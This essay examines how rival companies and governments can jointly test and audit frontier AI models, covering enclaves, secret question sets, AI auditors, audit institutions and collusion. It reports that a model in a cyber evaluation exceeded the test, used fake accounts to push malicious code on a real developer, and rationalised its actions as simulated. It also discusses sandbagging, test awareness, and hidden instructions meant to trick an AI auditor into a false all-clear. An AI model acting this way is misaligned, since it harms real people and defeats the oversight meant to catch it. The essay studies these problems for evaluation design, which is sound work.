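Suspicion can also make bad behaviour harder to interpret. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing Mythos 5's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according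 to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulated copies of the original evaluation to test whether the model's attacks could be excused by a belief that everything was simulated. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but it gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

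XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested. A signed record of every run would not settle that disagreement.

### Choosing what to test

The parties also have to agree on a subject for the test. One government may fear attacks on its power grid, another may fear biological weapons, and a campaign group may worry about chatbots manipulating teenagers. The owner would rather avoid any subject on which its model does badly. If there are ten possible subjects and each of these four parties vetoes two, with no overlap, only two remain, probably the two that worry people least.

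UK AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so the parties can't extrapolate from a low score in one area to areas they didn't test. If a compromise test leaves out one party's main fear, its score can be correct and still reassure only the other parties.

The parties may also disagree about the type of test. UK AISI says nobody should draw strong conclusions from automated tests alone. To find out whether a model helps amateurs, the institute compares people who use the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Such a study takes weeks, and the participants have to read the model's answers, so it can't run entirely inside an enclave.

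A better compromise is to let each party add a section on a subject of its choice, which the others can't veto. The others could still limit the number of questions and the format of the results. If the parties publish a separate score for each section, they don't need to agree on how many points in biology are worth one in cybersecurity.

### Pooling secret questions

The parties can use the same design when they agree on the subject but don't trust each other's questions. Each party writes its own set, publishes a hash of it and sends the encrypted questions to the enclave. The enclave gives the model all the questions in random order and reports one score per contributor, so a party that trusts nobody else's questions can rely on the score for its own. These separate scores are less precise than an overall score because each covers fewer questions. A score of 62 percent on 200 questions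 has a margin of error of about 7 points, compared with about 4 points for an overall score on 600.

Suppose contributors A, B and C each bring 200 questions on the same subject, and the model scores 62, 60 and 78 percent. On A's and B's 400 questions together it scores 61 percent, which is 17 points lower than on C's. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.61 × 0.39/400 + 0.78 × 0.22/200) ≈ 0.038

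or 3.8 points, so C's set differs from the others by about 4.5 standard errors. Chance would produce such a gap far less than once in a thousand tests, even allowing for the fact that any of the three sets could have been the odd one out.

C's questions may have leaked. If the model always answers leaked questions correctly and would otherwise have scored 61 percent, a leak of about 87 of C's 200 questions would explain the gap. But C may instead have written easier questions. The parties can't tell from the three scores which explanation is right, so they need further checks.

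| Check | If C's questions leaked | If C's questions are easier |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model that can't have seen any of the questions | It scores about the same on all three sets | It also does better on C's set |
| Have C reword its questions and change the numbers | The score falls towards 61% | The score stays near 78% |
| Have C's authors write 200 new questions in the same way | The score falls towards 61% | The score stays near 78% |

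The parties could run the check in the first row on a model whose weights someone hashed before C wrote its questions. If that model scores 50, 48 and 66 percent, C's questions are easier. If it scores 50, 48 and 49 percent, the 17-point gap appears only in the model under test. That difference between the two models is about three standard errors, which is good evidence of a leak. The comparison model should be about as capable as the one under test, because a much weaker model may fail questions that a strong one answers easily.

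These checks won't catch a small leak. If 20 of C's questions had leaked, its score would rise by about 4 points, or one standard error, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

In a test of dangerous abilities, the model's owner usually wants a low score. The owner could use leaked questions to train the model to fail them, so the parties should be as suspicious of a question set with an unusually low score as of one with an unusually high score. But a contributor can also cause an unusual score without a leak. A contributor that wants to protect the owner could write questions no model can answer, and one that wants to raise an alarm could label trivial questions dangerous.

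### Questions that outsiders cannot criticise

Somebody other than C has to read C's questions to find out whether they are easy, trivial or faulty. People found the scoring bug that affected the MATH benchmark because the benchmark's solutions were public. A similar fault in a secret test could go unnoticed for years.

One remedy is to release the questions later. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor's test stays secret but its hash is public, so if the auditor releases the test, anyone can confirm that it is the one used to evaluate the model. But by then a government may already have acted on the score, and some biology questions may always be too dangerous to publish.

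Alternatively, a third party could read a random sample. If a reviewer reads 40 of C's 200 questions and finds no faults, the parties can be 95 percent confident that no more than 12 of the 200 are faulty. She must choose the sample after C has published its hash, so that C can't replace the bad questions. A sample is less useful for spotting a missing topic, and the reviewer is one more person who could leak what she reads.

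Scoring is easier to share. UK AISI has language models grade open-ended answers using experts' marking guides, and adjusts the models to match human experts' scores. In a joint test, the enclave could run two grading programs from different organisations and report how often they disagree. If they disagree on 12 of 200 answers, the choice of grader can change the score by at most 6 percentage points. UK AISI also records its methods, scoring rules and the form of its conclusions before it gets access to a model. The parties could do the same and publish a hash of this record, so that they could detect any later change to what counts as passing.

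*Hashmarks* (2023) proposes a test whose questions can be public while the answers stay secret. Test writers publish only hashes of the correct answers, and a developer hashes its model's answers to see whether they match. Outsiders can then criticise the questions. But the method works only for questions with a single exact answer that is hard to guess, since anyone can hash all four options of a multiple-choice question and find the one that matches. A dishonest developer can also misreport its score, so the paper recommends the method only for developers who want to know what their models can do.

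Baker and colleagues considered the same conflict for treaty verification. If the methods are public, experts can find flaws in them and all sides can come to trust them, but cheats can study them too. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details and keeping others secret. For a joint test, the parties could publish the topics, the scoring rules and sample questions. Outsiders could then criticise the test's design, but they would have to trust a reviewer about the actual questions.

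### Tests that nobody can write in advance

A test with secret questions and a fixed scoring rule suits an enclave because both sides can approve the whole program beforehand. The tests that would best reveal a model's hidden abilities, or how it responds to being tested, are harder to specify in advance. An investigator might fine-tune the model, form a suspicion from the result and then examine the model's internals, with each step depending on the one before.

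An investigation becomes very slow if every step needs approval. In the 2024 trial, agreeing on a test with five rows of data took about 27 minutes. At that rate, an investigation with 50 steps would take more than 22 hours of calls, and code for a commercial model would need much closer review. The owner could instead approve a general set of tools for retraining and inspecting the model, but the evaluator could also use those tools to extract secrets.

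The results of such tests also contain far more information than a score. If a model has 80 layers with 8,000 activations each, its activations for a single token comprise 640,000 numbers. Fine-tuning may also produce a model more dangerous than the original, and someone then has to guard the new model.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send prompts. Companies could let them work on site under the same confidentiality agreements as employees. The paper points out that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, because competitors regularly try to recruit them. This is a good argument for companies, but a government can't rely on lawsuits to keep a rival state's inspectors quiet. Even inspectors who worked only in a jointly trusted data centre would go home remembering what they had seen.

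### An AI system as the auditor

Baker and colleagues note that an AI auditor, unlike a fixed test, can design new tests based on what it finds, and that its memory can be wiped afterwards, unlike a person's. Scher and Thiergart suggest that rival states jointly build an "Evaluations Bot" to run this kind of open-ended investigation. Both sides would check the hashes of the bot's weights and instructions and send their secrets into the enclave. The bot would fine-tune and question the model for as long as necessary, then report only an agreed verdict, such as "yes", "no" or "inconclusive".

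In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) describe a general approach in which the parties agree on a model, its instructions, the inputs it accepts and the outputs it may give. For Yao's millionaires, the model would be instructed to identify the larger of two numbers and could output only "first" or "second". The model must retain nothing between tasks, information must leave only by the agreed route, and the model must be competent and trustworthy. Shumailov and colleagues thought in 2025 that these three conditions were only partly achievable.

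In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built a prototype and found that an enclave alone was not enough, because the model could reveal one party's secrets in its answers to another. They trained the model to resist this and added a program that checks its answers and rewords any that reveal too much. Leakage became negligible, even when the attackers knew about the defences, and the model lost less than 6 percentage points on other tasks. But the private computations were tasks like answering questions about a private document, which is much easier than finding an ability that a frontier model's owner has hidden.

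Either side could try to manipulate the auditor. The owner could hide instructions in its code telling the auditor to report no problems, and the evaluator could hide instructions in its questions telling it to reveal details of the model's design. Restricting the auditor to a short verdict protects the owner's secrets well, but it doesn't prevent a false all-clear, which takes only one word. The parties could let the owner appeal an accusation by sending more evidence into the enclave. That would correct some false alarms, but nobody is likely to appeal against a false all-clear, because the owner benefits from it and the evaluator doesn't know about it.

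If the auditor is a model with public weights, which is the simplest way to let both sides inspect it, the owner can also practise on an identical copy. If one hidden note in 10,000 works, an owner with a single attempt would almost certainly fail, but one that first tries a million notes on its copy will find about a hundred that work. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge this problem with public models.

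The parties could build several auditors and choose one at random after the owner submits its model. A note that works on only one of five auditors would then succeed 20 percent of the time. They could also finish training the auditor inside the enclave on data that neither side has seen, so neither has an exact copy of the auditor to practise on. Both remedies are weaker if the same trick works on many similar models.

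Both sides might also accept an AI auditor that has a bias neither has noticed. Having five auditors from different countries decide by majority vote could reduce this risk. If each is wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in less than 1 percent of cases. But developers train their models on similar text with similar methods, so the auditors may share blind spots. If all five share one that affects 5 percent of cases, the majority will be wrong at least that often.

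Shumailov and colleagues concede that they can offer only heuristic guarantees, because instructions in ordinary language are too imprecise to be mathematically proven correct. Scher and Thiergart add that a model capable enough for the job may not be trustworthy. An auditor might also recognise the tests that the parties use to vet it, so test awareness would be a problem for the auditor as well as for the model it audits.

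The parties could check an auditor by training some models to hide an ability, mixing them with models that hide nothing, and seeing which ones the auditor caught. In December 2025, UK AISI published the results of an "auditing game" that evaluated ten methods of detecting this kind of concealment, known as sandbagging. If an auditor caught all of 60 planted cases, the parties could be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent of cases of that kind. The planted models would work much like the explosions of known yield that seismologists used for calibration, although an owner could still hide an ability in a way that the planted cases didn't cover. Until auditors have a record like that, an alarm from one would be a good reason to send human inspectors, but the parties could not rely on an all-clear to skip an inspection.

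## Joint tests and audits that rest on institutions

AI auditors are still prototypes, but companies and governments already test one another's models by simpler means. They sign an agreement, open an account on the owner's system, and rely on the risk to reputation to deter cheating. They have no chip or proof to verify the result, so it matters who chose the test, who ran it, who could read the raw answers and who was free to publish.

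### Two competitors test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) published its results in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, which compares Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four OpenAI models. OpenAI's staff tested the Claude models through Anthropic's public interface. Both companies relaxed some model safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

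Each company chose its tests, ran them and wrote its own report. Neither handed over its weights, but the test questions reached a competitor's computers in readable form, so each company had to trust the other not to keep them. Each also had to trust that the model behind the interface was the one it had asked for. Readers have to trust that both companies ran the tests as described.

The exchange was more independent. A competitor has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to publish them. But both companies knew they were about to publish reports on each other's models, which gave each a reason to be lenient.

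Even if the companies were gentle, they still published some unwelcome results. OpenAI tested whether a model puts its developer's instructions above a user's. In one test, the hidden instructions contained a password, and the user tried to trick the model into revealing it, for example by asking for a poem whose first letters spelled it out. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 got perfect scores. When a user's request contradicted the hidden instructions, the Claude models did slightly better than o3 and much better than OpenAI's other models. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

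Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic's tests revealed no serious misalignment in any of the models. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. The Claude models were more cautious but often flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions.

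OpenAI warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions. It knew its own models better than Anthropic's, had barely adapted its tests, and was looking for kinds of bad behaviour without estimating how often they occur in real use. It also warned that in the test of conflicting instructions, people had searched for prompts that defeated particular models, and OpenAI had then given the same prompts to the other models. That warning applies to any test that a company builds for its own models.

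Replaying prompts in this way favours the model they were not collected from. Suppose two models each give in to 5 percent of manipulative prompts, and a fifth of the prompts that defeat one also defeat the other. If testers collect 100 prompts that defeat the first model and replay them to the second, they will count 100 failures for the first and 20 for the second, although the models are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledged that the Claude models' good result was to be expected for this reason. The bias can also favour a company's own newer models, if it has trained them to resist the prompts in its tests. A result is more convincing if it holds in both companies' tests.

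The companies could also have disagreed about what counts as a good answer. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and made more false statements. Suppose one model declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while another declines 10 and gets 50 right and 40 wrong. The first would be better for someone who acts on every answer without checking it, and the second for someone who checks the answers. Secure hardware would not settle which score to report.

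By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, so its half of the results described models it was replacing. Shortly after the tests, a dispute over terms of use led Anthropic to withdraw the access it had given OpenAI, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. OpenAI had called the exchange a pilot and wrote that standard testing software would make future rounds easier, but both companies would also have to agree again before another round.

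### What friendly testers can learn

Governments have organised joint tests among allies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was founded in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network held testing exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025.

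The February 2025 exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The same three countries led the July exercise, on AI agents that plan and carry out tasks with tools. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the July exercise's subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI does not name the United States among the participants.

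The members chose the tests together, ran them and published the results as a network. They had little reason to cheat one another, so they could take most of the five conditions on trust and concentrate on validity. Their stated goal was to improve testing methods, not to certify any model.

Even testers who trust each other need to compare methods, for example when they test a model in several languages. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 4 percent of dangerous requests in both English and Swahili. If the marking program works perfectly in English but mistakes 6 percent of safe Swahili answers for unsafe ones, it will report 4 percent in English and 9.8 percent in Swahili (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.06). The model would seem more than twice as dangerous in Swahili because of a fault in the marking. A Kenyan tester could notice this by reading the answers, but not from the scores alone.

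If two institutes give the same questions to the same model but report different scores, such as 70 and 62 percent, they can find the cause by each marking the answers the other collected.

| | Marked by A's program | Marked by B's program |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that A collected | 70% | 64% |
| Answers that B collected | 68% | 62% |

B's program scores both sets of answers 6 points lower than A's program does, and both programs score the answers B collected 2 points lower than those A collected. So most of the disagreement comes from marking, and the institutes should check the marking programs first. The other 2 points could come from different instructions to the model, different settings or chance.

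Such comparisons would also be useful to rivals. If friendly institutes often differ by 8 points when they test the same model, an 8-point difference between American and Chinese testers is not evidence that anyone cheated. Without that baseline, each side might mistake an ordinary difference in method for fraud, as American officials mistook random error in estimates of Soviet explosions for cheating.

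The network has since focused more on the science behind testing, as UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes, and in 2026 the network published a document of best practices. Its members still have national interests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American member, hosted a meeting on automated tests in December 2025. Two months later, CAISI (2026) announced that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, as well as for sound measurement.

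### Testing a rival's model without its help

CAISI also tests Chinese models without involving China, because several Chinese companies publish their models' weights. It evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 and has since tested Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The mutual privacy problem disappears when an evaluator can download the weights, since the owner has no weights left to protect and the evaluator can keep its questions on its own computers.

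In one of these evaluations, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers were highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, a difference that a test in English alone would have missed.

However, the developers had no say in which tests CAISI chose or how it presented the results. When CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. He added that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The measurements may still be right, but a Chinese official would have little reason to rely on them.

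Chinese readers can also find other measurements. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that top Chinese models were only about 3 percent behind on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. The figures use different units and refer to different months, so they don't contradict each other. But each government can quote the one it prefers, because the two have not agreed on a measure.

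In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a week after the model came out and a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Their first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking. It never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

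The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable models completed it in six and seven. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the average number of steps is more informative.

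The two institutes noted that the simulated network had no defenders, and that they had run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. They did not explain the hosting problem, but an evaluator would have good reason not to send its private tests to a model on someone else's servers. They reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. They had the American models' safeguards switched off, which is hard to do with a closed model unless its owner cooperates.

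A second institute makes the result somewhat more credible because both institutes would have to agree to a false report. But the United Kingdom is an American ally, so this may not persuade Beijing. ExploitBench offers better reassurance because it is public, and Moonshot or a Chinese government laboratory could run it on the same model and publish any discrepancy.

| Test | Who chose and ran it | Who could read the model's answers | Who published | What readers had to take on trust |
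|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Each company, on the other's models | Both companies | Each company, separately | Faithful run, secrecy and identity |
| The institutes' network, 2025 | The participating institutes | The institutes that ran each part | The network | Most conditions, while the members studied validity |
| CAISI's tests of downloaded Chinese models | CAISI | CAISI | CAISI | Faithful run and independence |
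| Kimi K3, July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Both institutes and possibly the host | Both institutes | Faithful run, independence and, until the weights came out, identity |

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. The chance to learn about the other side is a good reason for each government to take part, but it also gives each a reason to say little about itself.

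During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The quoted passages are almost identical and neither mentions testing, but the American one refers to "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese one to AI.

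In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides in the dialogue expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not mention testing in the remarks Reuters reported. He also called American companies' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree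 on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on safety, which Bessent's account doesn't confirm. Three days before the meeting, the US government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should now use their dialogue to discuss what a developer must do before it releases a powerful system, because an incident channel only helps once something has gone wrong. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking at a Washington event covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), proposed technical exchanges without binding limits on either side. Specialists could discuss how to test for loss of control, how to build secure test environments, and what to do about models that behave differently when they recognise a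 test.

At the same event, James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He thought shared standards and guidelines were more realistic. Similarly, in the 1980s, disagreement over how to measure explosions held up the test ban treaty for years, which was a reason to begin with the measurements. Sheehan proposes something close to this.

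An exchange of methods is still much less than a joint test. If American specialists explain how they test for dangerous hacking skills and China then tests its own models the same way, the United States learns only what China chooses to report. The exchange could make the tests more valid, but it would not help meet the other four conditions. It might even make the tests less valid, because a developer that knows a test in detail can train its models to pass it. Sheehan's topics are well chosen in this respect, because both countries have reason to want better tests for loss of control and neither gains much from fooling its own testers.

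The two governments could go one step further at little risk by both testing the same open models, perhaps one from each country, and comparing every answer. The weights would already be public, and the two sides could compare hashes to confirm that they had the same file. If their scores differed, the specialists could mark each other's answers to find out why. American and Soviet scientists did something similar when they measured the same explosions with their own instruments. The two sides would learn how much their methods differ before anything important depended on them, though they would not learn what either country's secret models can do.

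### Auditing the company as well as the model

An audit examines the company that built the model as well as the model itself. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy, co-founded AVERI to promote such audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a think tank trying to make outside auditing of the most advanced AI "effective and universal". AVERI tested Gemini in Google's double-blind pilot.

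Brundage and more than 30 other researchers set out their plan in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which appeared with AVERI's launch in January 2026. They define an audit as a rigorous third-party check with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies a company's safety and security claims and compares its systems and practices with agreed standards.

An auditor with access to a company's internal records could check things that test scores can't show. By comparing release records with test records, the auditor could find out whether the company released the version it had tested, which outsiders currently can't do. The plan also covers models the company uses only internally, its protection against theft, and how it makes safety decisions. An auditor could therefore discover that the company has a stronger model than the one it submitted for testing, or that managers overruled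 a warning before a release.

The plan has four AI Assurance Levels. A higher level means readers can be more confident in an audit's findings, not that the company is safer. A high-level audit could find that a model is dangerous, and a brief check could find no problems because it missed most of them. Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models, and level 4 would provide "treaty-grade" assurance, according to The Decoder.

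Brundage and his co-authors recommend level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI in general. If this level roughly describes what the more open companies already do, it would require little change from them, but more from companies that allow no outside testing. Level 4 is far more ambitious. An auditor working for rival states would have to assume that the company, and perhaps its government, was trying to deceive it, and the tools for ruling that out are mostly unfinished. The plan lists technical readiness for the higher levels as a goal still to be achieved.

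It also calls for high standards, so that audits don't turn into box-ticking or fall behind the technology, and for stronger incentives for companies to take part. The number of auditors would have to grow greatly and quickly without a loss of quality. These goals conflict because few people know how to examine a frontier model, and many of them work for the companies that need auditing. A strict standard for auditors would keep their number small at first, while a loose one would let companies choose an undemanding auditor.

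AVERI is small. When it launched, it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies, who Brundage said "would like to see more accountability".

European rules may create some demand for audits. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies whose models could pose "systemic risks" need to give outside evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune (2026). The EU's AI Act also requires a formal assessment of AI systems for certain sensitive uses, such as deciding who gets a loan or social benefits, but for those two uses the system's provider can do the assessment itself. Some readers still think these rules imply a need for independent auditors. But an evaluator with access only to a model, and not to the company's records, can't do most of what Brundage and his co-authors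 propose.

### What people can do that a proof cannot

Human testers' main advantage over a fixed program is that they can change their questions. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, it included scenarios about spirituality, bizarre behaviour and whistleblowing, which OpenAI had not prioritised in its own tests. OpenAI found them valuable because they showed how its models behaved in situations it had not planned for. Such surprises would have been less likely if the two companies had approved every question in advance, as they would for an enclave.

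People can also notice when a score is wrong. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models were about as resistant as o3 once OpenAI accounted for its automated grader's errors. An enclave would have signed the uncorrected score. Only people can judge whether a company's reasons for releasing a model were sensible, because hashes don't record what the managers knew.

But the owner can refuse access, withdraw it later, or set terms the testers can't accept, as ARC Prize found with Claude Fable 5. Testers who want to be invited back also have a reason to avoid embarrassing the owner. An owner can also refuse to use an enclave, but once a test in one has started, neither side can change the program they agreed to.

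Governments can put pressure on their own testers too. CAISI's staff work in a department whose head has publicly celebrated one kind of result. There is no evidence that he influenced the measurements, and the report on Kimi K3 contains many details that others can check. But a reader in another country can't tell from a signed report whether its authors were free to publish the opposite conclusion.

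Enclaves and proofs could help human auditors by making refusals more informative. Suppose three of ten companies are hiding a serious problem, and all three refuse an audit. If three of the seven honest companies also refuse because they fear their secrets will leak, there is a 50 percent chance that a company that refuses is hiding something. If auditors can protect secrets well enough that only one honest company still refuses, the chance rises to 75 percent. A regulator could then reasonably treat a refusal as grounds for an investigation.

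## How collusion and capture survive a joint test

A tester who is free to publish a damaging result may still choose not to because of collusion, capture or a shared interest. The independence premise fails in such cases.

Collusion is a secret agreement between parties that are supposed to check each other. A laboratory might pay an evaluator to drop its hardest questions, or a cloud company and a chip manufacturer might work together to break an enclave.

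Capture is an evaluator's drift towards the interests of the party it evaluates, and it doesn't require an agreement between them. An evaluator that has worked with one company for years may hire the company's former staff, come to find its explanations reasonable, and stop asking for records it expects the company to withhold.

Parties have a shared interest when they all want the same misleading result from the start, so nobody has to bribe or persuade anybody. Suppose five laboratories design a test together, and each has a model that would fail a hard test. They may settle on an easy one after an open discussion in which everyone gives technical reasons and believes them.

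Investigators are more likely to find collusion than capture or a shared interest, because collusion leaves behind messages, payments and people who know about it. Capture is visible, if at all, only as a pattern across many tests. A shared interest may leave no evidence, because the minutes of the parties' meetings would describe ordinary technical discussions.

### Whether opposed parties police each other

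Suppose three parties check a test, and any one of them could expose a false result. Someone who wants a false result has a 20 percent chance of being able to buy each checker. If those chances are independent, all three fail with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that all three want the same false result anyway. The probability that nobody exposes it becomes

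0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 0.107

or 10.7 percent, which is 13 times as high.

| Checkers | All fail, if nobody shares an interest | All fail, with a 10% chance of a shared interest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.03% |
| 3, plus an outsider who never shares their interest | 0.16% | 2.1% |

These numbers are invented, but in general, adding more checkers of the same kind can't reduce the risk below the chance that they all want the same thing. Adding one outsider with different interests helps far more, even if the outsider is as easy to bribe as the others.

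It matters what the parties disagree about, because rivals who dispute whose model is best may still agree on how strict a test should be.

| Parties | What they are opposed about | What they may all want |
|---|---|---|
| Competing laboratories | Whose model is best | A lenient test that lets all of them release sooner |
| Established laboratories | Whose model is best | An expensive test that newcomers can't afford |
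| Rival governments | Who is ahead | A test that leaves out secret military systems |
| A laboratory and its regular evaluator | How well the model did | A smooth test, so that the work continues |
| A government and its domestic companies | How strict the rules should be | Good results for domestic models |

A test can be both expensive to take and easy to pass, which would suit established laboratories best.

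Repeated testing can also give rivals a shared interest in going easy on each other. Suppose a laboratory would gain $5 million in business by exposing a fault in a rival's model, but the rival could cost it $20 million by being just as thorough in the next round. The laboratory gains more by keeping quiet if it thinks the chance of another round is above 25 percent. The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic was a pilot, and they had not agreed to a second round. A permanent exchange would improve their methods, but it would also give them more reason to overlook each other's faults.

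Opposition still helps when the parties disagree about the result. An American inspector has no obvious reason to hide a Chinese violation. Opposition helps least when the parties negotiate the scope of the test and the pass mark, because their interests are most likely to coincide there.

### Who pays and who picks the evaluator

The best evidence on auditors paid by the companies they audit comes from Indian factories. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants that could cause heavy pollution to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measures the plant's emissions in three seasons and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

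According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while an honest one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

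Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
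- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, often just barely. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm gave fewer false readings under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from plants getting better auditors. Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced it the most.

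This is unusually strong evidence that honest reporting depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. Certificates and term limits had not made reporting honest, because a plant could still shop for a lenient auditor. AI companies can shop for evaluators in the same way, and instead of money they can offer early access to a new model, which is very valuable to an evaluator.

The comparison is limited because the colleges could check an auditor by measuring the same pollutant at the same place, whereas AI evaluators often disagree about what to measure. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant that refused an audit, yet about 30 percent of the plants in the study submitted no report each year, and the new rules did not significantly change that share. Most AI companies face no comparable penalty for refusing an outside test.

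### Who sets the test and who has seen it

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original and extremely difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but Epoch AI did not acknowledge this publicly until December, at about the time OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored around 25 percent, compared with under 2 percent for earlier models. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems learned of OpenAI's role only at that point.

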